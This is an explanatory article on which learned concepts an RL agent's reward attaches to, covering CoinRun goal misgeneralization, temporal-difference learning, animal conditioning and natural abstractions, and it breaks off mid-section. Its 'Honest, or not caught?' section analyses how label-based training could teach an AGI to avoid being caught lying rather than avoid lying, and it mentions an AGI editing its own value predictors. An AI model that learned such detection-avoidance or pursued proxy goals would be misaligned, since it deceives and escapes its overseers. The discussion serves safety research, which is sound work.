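# Checking which learned concepts an agent's reward has become attached to, and whether they will hold

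## What does it mean for reward to attach to a concept?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error from a reward signal, a number that scores how well things are going. During training, the agent comes to treat some things as good because reward has tended to follow them. Which things it treats as good depends partly on what the programmers chose to reward and partly on the concepts it has learned for describing its surroundings.

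If an agent is rewarded for reaching a coin that always lies beside a wall, it may learn to value the coin or the wall, because either fits the rewards equally well. The difference shows only when someone moves the coin away from the wall. AI safety researchers would like to find out which concept the agent values before that happens. They would also like to know whether that concept will still make sense to the agent once it understands the world better.

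### Reward, value and the critic

At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward. Its policy assigns a probability to each possible action in every state. Programmers write the reward function, the code that computes the reward. In CoinRun, a simple video game for studying how well agents generalize, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It receives a reward of 10 for touching the coin and no reward for anything else.

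Since most steps in such a game pay nothing, the reward of the moment is a poor guide to action. What counts is the sum of the rewards to come, with later rewards discounted. If R₁, R₂, R₃ are the next rewards and γ (the discount rate) is a number between 0 and 1, the discounted return is

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ at 0.9, a coin that the agent will touch on its third step from now contributes 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1. The value of a state s is the return that the agent can expect on average if it starts there and follows its policy π:

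V(s) = E[G | start in s, follow π]

The agent has to estimate this quantity from experience, and the learned estimate is its value function. In most modern agents, a neural network called the critic computes the estimate. A second network, the actor, represents the policy. Agents with both networks are called actor-critic agents.

The critic improves by comparing one estimate with the next. Say the agent moves from state s to state s′ and collects reward R on the way. The temporal-difference error is

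δ = R + γV(s′) − V(s)

and the learning rule adds a fraction α of this error to the old estimate V(s). Suppose the agent stands one step from the coin, the critic's estimate there is 2, and α is 0.1. The agent steps onto the coin, collects 10, and the level ends, so there is nothing further to expect. The error is 10 + 0 − 2 = 8, and the estimate rises from 2 to 2.8. On a later run the agent passes through the position two steps from the coin, where the estimate stands at 1. No reward arrives on that step. But the next position is now worth 2.8, so the error is 0 + 0.9 × 2.8 − 1 = 1.52, and this estimate rises too, to about 1.15. Value thus spreads backward from the reward to whatever reliably comes before it. The same error trains the actor: a positive δ makes the action just taken more likely in future, a negative one less likely.

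### Why an agent can want only what it can represent

The arithmetic above treats each state as an entry in a table, which works for a toy problem. But CoinRun generates new levels, so the agent rarely sees the same screen twice. The critic therefore has to compute value from features that many screens share, and training determines which features it uses.

Some agents also learn a world model, which represents how things are and what leads to what, and use it to plan. The model contains variables that stand for kinds of things, events or properties. These variables are the agent's learned concepts, and together they form its ontology. No programmer labels them, and while one may closely match the English word "coin", another may match nothing that people have a name for. Many agents, including the CoinRun agents below, have no separate world model, only a network that turns screen images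 into actions and value estimates. For these agents, we use "concept" more loosely to mean an internal feature that tracks something in the game.

Wanting a thing, as meant here, is rating a situation or plan more highly because it includes that thing. This requires a concept of the thing. Someone who has never heard of mangoes may love the first one they taste, but until then they cannot crave a mango or plan a trip to buy one, because their world model has no variable for value to attach to. Value can also attach to a concept that matches nothing in the world. Many people's world models contain ghosts, for example, and a person can fear or long for one. When a later and better world model drops such a concept or splits it, it is unclear what happens to the value attached to it.

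### What programmers reward and what agents pursue

The common claim that a reinforcement-learning agent "wants reward" conflates the reward function, which programmers write, the value function, which the agent learns, and whatever the agent in fact pursues. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which all three differ in a single agent.

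The team trained agents on CoinRun levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still got past the enemies and obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, but they generally ignored the coin. To see what the critic had learned, the team compared its value estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, some with a coin in view and some without. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. Finally, the team added an end wall that the agent could pass through. If the actor had been following the critic's estimates, it would have stopped at the wall, where they peaked, or come back to it. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right through it every time. So the programmers rewarded getting the coin,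 the critic gave its highest value to being at the wall, and the actor aimed to move right.

Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralization for cases where an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues something other than the training reward. The reward function itself was correct. The image comparison is convincing evidence that the critic's value estimate does not depend on the coin. It is less precise evidence of what the estimate does depend on, because the end of a level differs from the middle in more than one way.

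*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why good scores in training offer so little protection. It defines a proxy goal as a reward function whose optimal behavior is similar to the true goal's in most training situations but radically different in some new ones. The paper proves that training for the highest average reward is open to goal misgeneralization when the situations that separate the proxy from the true goal are rare enough. If only one training level in a thousand separates them, an agent that follows the proxy and earns nothing on that level loses about a tenth of one percent of its average reward, which leaves training very little to correct. (The paper's remedy is to minimize the agent's worst expected shortfall from the best achievable reward, so that rare situations count in full.) Consistent with the proof, CoinRun agents went for the coin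 far more often when Langosco and colleagues placed it at random in just 2% of the training levels.

### A brain-like agent

CoinRun agents are small and have learned nothing outside their game. Much of the worry about concepts that fail under better understanding is about more capable systems that keep learning about the world while they act in it. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety and now works at the nonprofit Astera Institute, has described one such hypothetical system in detail. He asks on his page *My work on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) safety* how people could safely use AGI, meaning AI with the general competence of humans, if they invent it by copying or reinventing the brain's algorithms.

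Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns during life and a part that evolution has largely hardwired. The hardwired part, the Steering Subsystem, sits mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem.

1. The Thought Generator, which is more or less the cortex, produces a thought. "Thought" has a wide meaning here and takes in perceptions, memories and plans. Each is a pattern of active concepts in the world model.
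2. A large set of Thought Assessors, perhaps hundreds or thousands, grades the thought. Each is a learned predictor of one particular signal, such as a sweet taste or the onset of tears. One of them guesses the thought's valence, that is, how good or bad it is overall.
3. The Steering Subsystem combines these grades with its own information about pain, hunger and so on, and issues the actual valence.
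4. A thought with positive valence persists and can begin to control behavior. A thought with negative valence drops out, and the Thought Generator produces another.
5. When a prediction turns out wrong, the Steering Subsystem supplies a correction in hindsight, and the Thought Assessor adjusts.

The Thought Assessors exist to translate learned concepts into terms that innate circuits can use. Evolution could not have wired an innate circuit to the neurons that stand for "cake" or "income tax", because those concepts form only during life, in a different pattern in each brain. It could fix the categories on which thoughts are graded and leave the grading to learning.

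Byrnes's example is a first slice of prinsesstårta, a Swedish cake. Before the first bite, the Thought Assessors predict mild pleasure. The taste sets off a strong innate reaction that corrects this prediction, and from then on any thought that activates the concept of eating this cake gets a higher grade. Two years later, the idea of hinting for one before a birthday seems attractive, even with no cake present. A hardwired response to sugar and fat has given value to a learned concept. Several concepts were active during that bite, and how the learning rule, credit assignment, divides credit among them is a separate problem.

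An agent of this kind chooses plans by what its Thought Assessors have learned so far, not by calculating future reward. Byrnes, who has never taken cocaine, is confident that it would produce very intense feelings, yet reports that imagining taking it is mostly neutral. The world model contains this fact, but the Thought Assessors have had no experience from which to learn it. Knowing that something would bring reward is therefore not enough to create an attachment to it.

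The parts correspond fairly well to those of an actor-critic agent with a world model:

| Actor-critic agent | Byrnes's picture |
|---|---|
| Policy and world model | Thought Generator |
| Critic | The Thought Assessor that guesses valence |
| Value estimate | Guessed valence |
| Reward function | Hardwired circuits of the Steering Subsystem |
| Temporal-difference error | Gap between the guess and the Steering Subsystem's signal |
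| Usually no counterpart | Thought Assessors for taste, tears and other specific reactions |

The fit with textbook reinforcement learning is loose in places. Reward in a textbook agent depends on states and actions, whereas in Byrnes's picture a thought alone can trigger it. The actual valence is also a mixture of reward and value estimate. Much of the time the Steering Subsystem passes the guess through, but sometimes it overrides the guess. For example, an animal may have learned to dislike a cue that signals a salty taste, but when the animal is short of salt, the cue immediately becomes attractive.

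Byrnes presents this account as personal belief, not as the consensus of neuroscience. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, praises it as a "remarkable synthesis" of the literature, though the essay's author had proposed a related theory in 2016 and may have been inclined to agree. Byrnes expects evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, who think the cortex comes with innate specialized modules, to reject the premise that it learns from scratch. The likeness to temporal-difference learning is better supported. In Wolfram Schultz's experiments on monkeys, dopamine neurons at first responded to a drop of juice. After training, they responded to the cue that announced the juice, and their firing fell below its normal rate when the expected juice failed to come. The temporal-difference error behaves in the same way, though the match is not perfect. The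 problem of attachment arises for any agent that learns both its concepts and the values it puts on them, whether or not Byrnes is right about the neuroanatomy.

### Attachment as cause and effect

Take a critic with only two concepts, coin and wall, each of which is 1 when active and 0 when not. Let the value estimate be a weighted sum:

V = w_coin × coin + w_wall × wall

Suppose the coin and wall concepts are always active together in training, and the correct value is then 10. A critic can produce that value with weights of 10 on the coin and 0 on the wall, 0 and 10, or 5 and 5. All three critics give identical outputs in training, so those outputs can't be used to tell them apart. If we then turn the coin concept off and leave the wall concept on, the value falls by 10 for the first critic, 0 for the second, and 5 for the third.

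Value is attached to a concept, in a given situation, to the extent that changing the concept's activity changes the value estimate while everything else stays fixed. Attachment is therefore a causal relation. In the critic with all its weight on the wall, value has no attachment to coins, even though coins and high values go together perfectly throughout training.

A real critic is more complex than a weighted sum of two terms, so the strength of an attachment can vary between situations. A coin might matter only while the wall is out of view, for example. A concept can also have value only as a means to something else. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent in a maze where opening chests earned reward and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one. When the team reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest,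 although it could use only half of them. If keys had mattered only as a means, the surplus keys should have had no value. This suggests that keys had become a goal in themselves, but it is evidence about the actor, and the CoinRun agent shows that an actor's behavior can be a poor guide to the critic's values.

In the brain-like picture, the definition applies to the guessed valence, which is the learned part. The actual valence can change for reasons other than learning. For example, nausea makes even the plan of ordering a cake for next week unpleasant, because the Steering Subsystem weighs the same grades differently. The learned attachment to cake is still there when the nausea passes.

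A check on an agent's values therefore has to distinguish the concept that reward became attached to from those that were merely present when the reward came. It also has to establish whether that concept would survive if the agent understood the world better.

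## Which concept gets the credit when several predict the reward?

When several concepts are active when the reward arrives, the learning rule has to divide the credit among them. If two of them always occur together, the split depends on how quickly the agent learns about each concept and what it had learned before.

### Two features and one reward

Let features A and B always appear together, followed by a reward of 1. The critic adds up their weights, so V = w_A + w_B. Nothing comes after the reward, so the temporal-difference error is just the reward minus the estimate. The delta rule changes the weight of each active feature by that feature's learning rate times the shared error:

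error = 1 − (w_A + w_B)

change in w_A = α_A × error

change in w_B = α_B × error

If both weights start at 0 and both learning rates are 0.1, the error on the first trial is 1, and each weight rises to 0.1. On the second trial the error is 0.8, and each weight rises to 0.18. The error shrinks by a fifth on every trial, and the weights approach 0.5 each. If B's learning rate is three times A's, B's weight receives three quarters of every correction. If earlier trials with A alone have already brought its weight to 1, there is no error left when B is added, so B's weight stays at 0.

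| Weights at the start (A, B) | Learning rates | Weights at the end (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | equal | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 0, 0 | B three times A | 0.25, 0.75 |
| 1, 0 | any | 1, 0 |

As with the coin and the wall, the rewards determine only the sum of the weights, and how that sum is split among the concepts depends on the learning rates and starting weights. More training on the same situations cannot change the split because there is no error left to correct.

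Trials that separate the features can change the split. Suppose A and B each start with a weight of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1, and A sometimes appears alone and earns nothing. One such trial lowers A's weight to 0.45. The joint trials that follow restore the missing 0.05, half of it to A, which ends at 0.475. Each separating trial therefore removes a net 5% of A's weight, and it takes about 45 of them to bring the weight below 0.05. If one trial in a thousand separates the features, that takes about 45,000 trials. Yet the error fell below 1% of its initial size within the first 21 joint trials, so judging by prediction errors, the critic would have seemed fully trained almost from the start.

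Psychologists know this rule as the Rescorla–Wagner model of animal learning. *How common is a common error term?* gives the change in a cue's strength as ΔV = α × β × (λ − ΣV), where λ is the amount of learning that the outcome can support, ΣV is the combined strength of all the cues present, and α and β are learning rates for the cue and the outcome. All the cues share the error λ − ΣV, as A and B share one above.

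### What is active when the reward arrives

Byrnes's account of the brain-like agent starts from nearly the same rule. To a first approximation, whatever thought is active at the moment of correction gets the credit, because the Thought Assessors learn from the active thought. The results can be silly. Someone who unexpectedly wins a prize may come to feel good about their hard work, or about the lucky underwear they had on. They do not choose which, because in this account a simple algorithm assigns the credit.

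Byrnes adds that a Thought Assessor can credit only the concepts that reach it as input, which amounts to a built-in prior. Rats easily learn to freeze at a sound that precedes a shock and to feel sick at a taste that precedes vomiting, but they don't easily learn to freeze at a taste or feel sick at a sound. Byrnes suggests that the brain's nausea predictor may receive signals about taste and none about sound, which in the arithmetic above would be a learning rate of zero for sounds.

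Which concept gets the credit also depends on timing. If somebody punches you in the back while you are thinking about last night's television, your attention has to move to the punch before the brain assigns credit. Otherwise, thoughts of the program will make you brace for pain from then on. Byrnes thinks the brain mostly gets this order right. The delay is much longer with nausea, which creates an aversion to tastes from a few hours earlier, apparently because taste neurons stay in a flagged state for several hours after they fire.

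The first concept to predict the reward well also tends to keep the credit, because it leaves little prediction error that could shift credit to an equally good predictor. A better predictor can still displace it. An agent may be able to influence how credit is divided by choosing what to think about, much as people talk themselves into liking things. An AGI might even edit its own Thought Assessors.

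Much of this is conjecture about mechanisms, but researchers have studied the advantage of the first good predictor in laboratories since the 1960s.

### Kamin's rats

*Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning* (Kamin, 1967) describes experiments on hungry rats that had learned to press a bar for food. Four times in each daily session, a three-minute signal (a noise, a light, or both) ended in a half-second electric shock. A rat that has learned to expect the shock stops pressing during the signal, so Kamin divided the number of presses during the signal by the total for the signal and the three minutes before it. A ratio of .50 means the signal had no effect, and a ratio near zero means the rat almost stopped pressing.

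Each group then heard or saw one element alone. These are the median ratios for the light:

| Training | Ratio when the light came on alone |
|---|---|
| 8 trials with light and noise | .05 |
| 16 with noise, then 8 with both | .45 |
| 24 with noise, none with light | .44 |
| 4 with noise, then 8 with both | .26 |
| 16 with noise, then 24 with both | .45 |
| 16 with noise and a weak shock, then 8 with both and a strong shock | .14 |
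| 8 with noise, then 8 with both, strong shock throughout | .36 |

The first two groups saw the light followed by a shock equally often. One group feared it and the other hardly reacted, no more than rats that had never seen the light paired with a shock. Kamin called this effect blocking. Kamin's companion report, *"Attention-like" Processes in Classical Conditioning*, also reversed the roles and found that earlier training with the light blocked learning about the noise. Tripling the number of joint trials did not remove the blocking, which fits the arithmetic, since repetition has no effect without an error. Suddenly increasing the shock did remove it, because the noise no longer predicted the full outcome. The strength of the shock alone cannot explain this, since most of the blocking remained when the shock was strong from the beginning (last row).

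The rats noticed the light, although Kamin first suspected that they had not. Of 153 rats trained on 16 trials with the noise, 106 showed less fear when the light first joined it, and only 17 showed more. Kamin concluded that an animal learns about a signal only if what follows is surprising. The rats still learned a little about the light during the joint trials. When rats later received shocks after the light alone, those that had been through the joint trials learned faster than those that had not, with median ratios of .28 and .38. A single joint trial produced all of this advantage. The rats' fear had dipped on that first trial, so the shock was still slightly surprising.

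Unequal learning rates also have a counterpart in animal experiments. When Kamin paired the light with a faint noise from the start, the light alone gave a suppression ratio of .03 and the noise .42, although rats can learn to fear the faint noise when it is the only signal. Kamin proposed that fear of the light forms faster and then blocks learning about the noise. With a much stronger shock, rats learned quickly about either signal, and the light and noise each produced almost complete suppression.

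These ratios don't measure how much credit each cue gets. A light that shares the credit with a loud noise still stops nearly all pressing, so the ratio can't show whether the two shared it equally. The experiments do show that pairing a cue with an outcome is not enough for learning. *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* recounts that blocking was among the main findings that led Rescorla and Wagner to replace a separate error for each cue with a single error shared by all cues.

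Researchers dispute how reliably blocking occurs. Maes and colleagues reported 15 failures to replicate it. In *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, Seraganian (2022) replies that their methods differed from Kamin's in important ways, including the salience of the stimuli and the use of a single control procedure. Kamin had warned that the effect probably requires two signals of similar strength that animals do not confuse with each other. By then, the work had used more than 1,000 rats in over 100 groups, and a colleague had obtained very similar results with pigeons working for food. It seems safest to conclude that earlier learning can block learning about a new signal, but may not always do so.

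### Rats that want the lever

In blocking, two signals present at the same time compete for credit. A signal can also compete with the reward it predicts. In a standard experiment, a lever slides into the cage for eight seconds and withdraws, and food then drops into a cup some distance away, whatever the rat does. Some rats, called goal-trackers, wait at the cup, while others, called sign-trackers, approach the lever and press it repeatedly.

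Meyer, Lovic and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Individual Variation in the Propensity to Attribute Incentive Salience*, pooled data on 1,878 rats. They scored each rat from −1 (only the cup) to +1 (only the lever), based on how often, how reliably and how quickly it approached each. Two subpopulations had emerged by the fourth and fifth sessions. The team acknowledges that its cut-offs of −0.5 and +0.5 were somewhat arbitrary, but rats beyond them made only their preferred response on more than 80% of trials. Sign-trackers, the rats that prefer the lever, will also work to make it appear when no food follows. So rats that had the same training and had all learned that the lever meant food differed in whether they came to want the lever itself.

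If the value is attached to the lever itself, spoiling the food should not remove that value. Morrison, Bamkole and Nicola (2015), in *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation*, tested this with 48 rats and a sugar solution. After training, half the rats drank the solution in their home cages and then received an injection that made them ill. The others had the same drink and the same injection on different days. When the lever next appeared, without sugar, the rats that had learned to dislike sugar visited the cup less but kept going to the lever. Goal-trackers accounted for nearly all of this change. The team divided the rats at the median score, which was −0.466, so some of its "sign-trackers" would have counted as intermediate or as goal-trackers in other studies. *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model of sign-tracking* lists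 two other studies that found sign-trackers less sensitive to a spoiled reward, and one that contests the finding.

The backward spread of value in temporal-difference learning explains how a lever can become valuable, but not why this happens in only some of the rats. According to *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty*, the dopamine response moves from the food to the lever in sign-trackers, as the theory predicts, but stays with the food in goal-trackers. *Modelling Individual Differences in the Form of Pavlovian Conditioned Approach Responses* accounts for the difference with a computational model that combines two learning systems. One plans with a world model, and the other stores values directly, attaching them to separate features such as the lever and the cup instead of to whole situations.

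An attachment can also shift from one concept to another while the training stays the same. *Individual Differences in the Attribution of Incentive Salience* describes 24 sessions in which a lever signaled alcohol. Some rats began as goal-trackers and later shifted to the lever, which then became rewarding in itself. An experimenter who had stopped after ten sessions would have misclassified them. Someone who inspects an artificial agent's values only once, early in training, could make the same mistake.

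### How often the coin has to move

The CoinRun agents of 2021 trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, but this variety did not help them because the coin was in the same place in every level. Moving it in 2% of the levels greatly improved the result, and Langosco and colleagues found that moving it in more levels improved the result further.

Counting the coins an agent collects overstates how much it cares about them, because an agent running to the right will sometimes bump into one. As a baseline, the team worked out how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. Even the agents that had never seen the coin move got the real coin slightly more often than that. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on a training method that keeps multiple interpretations of the reward under consideration, repeated the comparison. Its standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, against a baseline of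 55.50%, and the paper suggests that the agent may simply have been better at avoiding monsters and lava.

How much the reward's position must vary in training evidently depends on the task. In a replication by Rohin Shah and colleagues, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), scattering the training coins over just the rightmost fifth of the level was enough to produce an agent that found coins anywhere. Langosco and colleagues used a maze with cheese in the upper right corner and let the cheese appear in a larger and larger region around that corner. The agent kept using the location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

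In another maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so position didn't help the agent find it. When the team then tested the agent with a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. The training rewards didn't favor color over shape, so whether the agent made a mistake depends on what the programmers intended. Its preference must have come from the network and the learning algorithm, whose built-in leanings are called inductive biases. These biases play the same role as the unequal learning rates in the two-feature example. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy relies on simpler features or provides more frequent feedback, as collecting keys does compared with opening chests.

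In an actor-critic agent, credit has to be divided among concepts twice, once in the actor and once in the critic. The CoinRun actor and critic used the same image-processing network and learned from the same rewards, yet the critic came to value the end wall and the actor to move right. Maps of the critic's sensitivity to each pixel highlighted the wall at least as much as the coin. The paper attributes the difference between actor and critic to their different inductive biases and calls the actor's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". An agent may therefore pursue the wrong thing even if its critic has learned the right values, so a check has to examine both the actor and the critic.

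### Searching for the levels that separate the rivals

Langosco and colleagues tried no shares between zero and 2%. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* tests shares in this range and tries its worst-case remedy in practice. The paper defines an agent's regret on a level as its expected shortfall there. A mouse that always runs to the corner of a maze, where the cheese usually is, has zero regret on ordinary levels but large regret when the cheese is elsewhere. An algorithm that selects the levels with the highest regret will therefore train the mouse repeatedly on levels where the cheese is elsewhere, even if they are too rare to affect the average much.

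Minimizing worst-case regret is certain to work in the ideal case, and the proof doesn't require a list of possible proxies. An agent that can see the whole level could in principle act perfectly on every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. An agent within some small amount ε of that minimum falls short of perfect play by at most ε on every level, and therefore on any mixture of levels it might meet later.

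Real training only approximates this. The team built three small grid worlds: one with cheese in a corner, one with cheese on a dish, and one with keys and chests. In each, they varied the share of separating levels from 0.001% to 10%. They compared ordinary training on randomly drawn levels with two methods that seek out high-regret levels. The simpler method stores and replays the high-regret levels it finds. The other also makes small edits to those levels to find more.

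With ordinary training, agents followed the proxy until the share reached about 10% in two of the worlds and 1% in the third. The 2% or less that was enough in CoinRun may therefore not be typical. In the cheese-in-the-corner world, all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%, and some at much lower shares. The editing method worked in all three worlds at every share above zero when the researchers gave it the exact best score for each level.

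Outside a toy world, nobody can supply that score, so the method has to estimate it, for example from the best result the agent has ever achieved on the level. In the keys and chests environment, levels with few chests seldom produce a high score by luck, so the algorithm underestimated the best possible score on them, and the editing method did worse than ordinary training. The search also has trouble finding rare levels. When the share of separating levels was zero, it succeeded only if its edits could create them from scratch.

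Even with a perfect search, the guarantee would cover only levels that the training environment can produce. If every piece of cheese in that environment looks the same, "cheese" and "thing that looks like this" still predict the reward equally well. The experiments also measured behavior, so they don't show which concept the critic values. And the method assumes that the reward is correct on the rare levels where the competing concepts predict different rewards, which the paper acknowledges may not be true in practice.

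### Honest, or not caught?

The assumption is harmless for coins and cheese, because the programmers know where the coin is, but it is much less safe for honesty. Byrnes points out that if people train an AGI by labeling its actions, they have no good way to distinguish "it said something dishonest" from "it got caught saying something dishonest".

Suppose reviewers read an agent's statements and give −1 to each one they find to be a lie and 0 to everything else. If they catch every lie in training, lying and getting caught always occur together. The agent may learn to avoid lying, getting caught, or some mixture of the two, and its training record will be the same in each case. Now suppose the reviewers miss some lies, so the agent receives 0 for them. Under the delta rule, these are separating trials, and each one reduces the penalty attached to lying, the concept the reviewers meant to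 penalize. The next lie they catch moves part of that penalty to getting caught. By the earlier arithmetic, with learning rates of 0.1, some 45 undetected lies would remove nine tenths of the aversion to lying.

More variety helped the CoinRun agent because the reward was right wherever the coin went. Here the reward can be wrong, so more variety could make matters worse. Searching for situations with high regret could also backfire. When an undetected lie would have earned more reward, an honest agent appears to have fallen short, so the algorithm would train it on more situations of that kind.

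One response is to set traps, situations in which the agent expects to get away with a lie but the reviewers know the truth. Traps can rule out some narrow versions of the rival, such as "do not let the person you are talking to notice", but not the broadest version. Someone has to find out that a statement is a lie to label it as one, so every −1 is also a case of getting caught. Timing may add to the problem. If the penalty arrives on discovery, then by Byrnes's rule the credit goes to whatever the agent is thinking at that moment, which is quite likely to be the discovery.

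Labeling other people's behavior avoids part of this problem. A video of Alice deceiving Bob can be labeled correctly even if Bob never finds out. But disliking the thought of Alice deceiving Bob is different from disliking the thought of deceiving someone oneself. Byrnes calls this the first-person problem, and has a vague idea for solving it but little hope that it would work.

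## What makes a concept robust or fragile?

Suppose training has gone well, and an agent has come to value honesty itself rather than just not getting caught. As the agent keeps learning, its picture of the world changes. If the new picture no longer includes the concept of honesty, or splits it into several concepts, the agent's good values may not last.

A robust abstraction is a concept that better-informed world models keep, or can translate without loss. Nobody can consult a better-informed model in advance, so researchers need signs of robustness that they can test now. There are four candidates:

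- Many separate parts of the world carry the information that the concept summarizes.
- The thing it stands for has effects of its own, instead of merely accompanying other causes.
- The concept predicts equally well in different surroundings.
- Models trained separately all arrive at it.

### Information found in many places

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth has built a research program on the idea that the structure of the world leads minds toward certain concepts. In the 2022 AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he divides this "natural abstraction hypothesis" into three claims: that many kinds of minds will converge on roughly the same concepts, that these are mostly the concepts people already use, and that they mostly summarize information that matters far from where it originated.

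The third claim rests on physics. Things interact directly only with their neighbors, and noise destroys most information as it passes from one to the next. Each collision between billiard balls roughly doubles any error in an estimate of a ball's direction, so the exact starting positions soon become useless for prediction. Wentworth has proved that only information that survives each stage almost perfectly can matter at a great distance. *The Plan* gives the example of a gas, which quickly loses every trace of its earlier state except its energy, volume and number of particles, no matter who studies it. Likewise, a water bottle contains an enormous number of particles, but six numbers can describe its position and orientation.

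Wentworth also points out that babies learn the word "apple" from one or two examples. There are far too many ways of sorting images for a baby to find the right one from so little evidence, so babies must already have a short list of things that words might mean. This is good evidence that humans share such a list, but weaker evidence that an AI would have the same one.

### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) give conditions under which a concept in one model is certain to have a translation in another. They use "latent" to mean a variable that a model infers instead of observing directly, which covers most learned concepts.

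Imagine that Alice and Bob each have a model of the same two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. These could be two small patches of a photograph of a bicycle. Both models make the same predictions about the patches, but they may explain them with different latents. Alice's latent L is a natural latent if it meets two conditions. Under mediation, someone who knows L can learn nothing more about one part by looking at the other:

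P(X₁, X₂ | L) = P(X₁ | L) × P(X₂ | L)

Under redundancy, either part alone is enough to work out L. If H(L | X) is the uncertainty about L, in bits, that remains after someone has seen X, then

H(L | X₁) = 0 and H(L | X₂) = 0

If each patch shows the bicycle's color plus its own random speckle, the color meets both conditions. Either patch reveals the color, and once we know it, the speckle in one patch gives no clue to the speckle in the other.

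Now suppose Bob uses the whole left patch, including its speckle, as a latent. This also meets the mediation condition, and anyone who knows Bob's latent can work out Alice's color from it. The reverse translation fails because the color doesn't determine the speckle.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that this holds in general. If Bob's latent mediates between the two parts, Alice can be sure that L is a function of Bob's latent, without knowing what that latent is, if and only if L is a natural latent. Either part alone reveals a natural latent, so it is information the two parts share, and Bob's latent must contain everything they share. Conversely, Bob's latent might be just the left patch or just the right patch, so Alice can be sure only if each patch alone reveals L.

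The proof also covers concepts that meet only the redundancy condition. Any such concept is a function of every latent that mediates, even if it does not mediate itself. The paper's worked example is of this kind, and it shows what happens when the conditions hold only approximately. Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, and then another 1,000 times. At the outset, every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. Carol uses a cruder concept, namely whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch. Someone who sees only the second batch can usually guess this correctly, and the uncertainty that remains averages 0.058 bits (a fair coin flip has 1 bit). The theorem then limits how much Carol's concept can lose in translation:

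uncertainty about the majority, given the bias ≤ mediation error + 2 × redundancy error = 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits

A statistician who thinks only about biases can therefore translate Carol's concept with little loss. Most of the loss comes from coins that are almost fair. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03 either way, so about 6% of coins are too close to fair to classify reliably. If each batch were a single flip, the redundancy error would be 0.92 bits. Twice that is more than the one bit at stake, so the theorem would give no guarantee.

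Here, Bob is the better-informed agent, perhaps Alice's own later self. The theorem requires both agents to divide the world into the same two parts and make the same predictions about them, and each agent's latents must explain everything that connects the parts. These assumptions are demanding because an agent that has learned more will usually predict some things differently. Wentworth and Lorell apply the theorem to scientific concepts with the restriction that a concept can carry over to a new theory insofar as the old theory predicted the relevant parts of the world correctly. A natural latent also may not exist, since an exact one requires the two parts to always satisfy some shared constraint, such as having the same color, and to be otherwise independent. The theorem shows that a translation exists, but not how to find it.

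It is also hard to tell which everyday concepts qualify. *A Test Suite for Concepts* criticizes writings on the subject for giving too few worked examples and connecting the mathematics too loosely to real concepts. Wentworth concedes in the AXRP interview that the theory can't yet handle mathematical concepts such as groups and fields.

### Causes and new surroundings

Information can be redundant without being about a cause. On a freezing day, people on almost any street are wearing gloves, so glove-wearing is nearly as redundant as the cold. Both predict burst water pipes, but changing whether people wear gloves has no effect on the pipes. A concept plays a causal role if changing the thing it stands for changes the outcomes the concept predicts. If an agent had learned to keep pipes intact but its value had become attached to bare hands, it would start confiscating gloves, which wouldn't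 protect the pipes.

The causation here is in the world, whereas attachment, as defined earlier, is a causal relation inside the agent. An agent can be strongly attached to a concept that has no causal role outside the agent.

Often nobody can run the experiment, but it may still be possible to compare different settings. In a hospital, where staff wear gloves all year, cold still predicts burst pipes but gloves don't. To do this for a learned concept, a researcher would fit the same relation separately in each setting and check whether it changed. The test can miss a fragile concept if the settings vary too little. In the original CoinRun training levels, for example, "the right-hand end" would have passed as a perfect predictor of reward.

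A concept can also be robust for one purpose and not for another. People once classed whales as fish, and Wentworth thinks this grouping is still more useful for studying the shape of whales' bodies. Biologists mostly study metabolism and genes, for which "mammal" works much better, and once they could read genetic code, evolutionary descent became the natural way to classify animals. Wentworth takes this to mean whales were always on the edge of two overlapping clusters, not that "fish" was a bad concept. If so, an agent that valued fish would have had trouble with whales but not with typical fish such as herring.

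### Do separately trained networks agree?

Wentworth expects AI systems to share many human concepts. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth contrasts this with the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent AI safety theorist who expects an AI's concepts to be "utterly alien". Wentworth reports that adopting Yudkowsky's view on this one point, and following through its implications, would lead to roughly Yudkowsky's overall picture of AI.

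Researchers have been testing a related claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. As *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) summarizes it, networks represent things in increasingly similar ways as they grow, even when some learn from images and others from text. This suggests the networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

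One common test takes a set of items, finds each item's nearest neighbors inside each of two networks, and counts how many neighbors the networks share. If both networks place "whale" next to "dolphin" and "seal", their representations of whales match on this test even if the networks share no individual variable, though this kind of match is weaker than sharing a concept.

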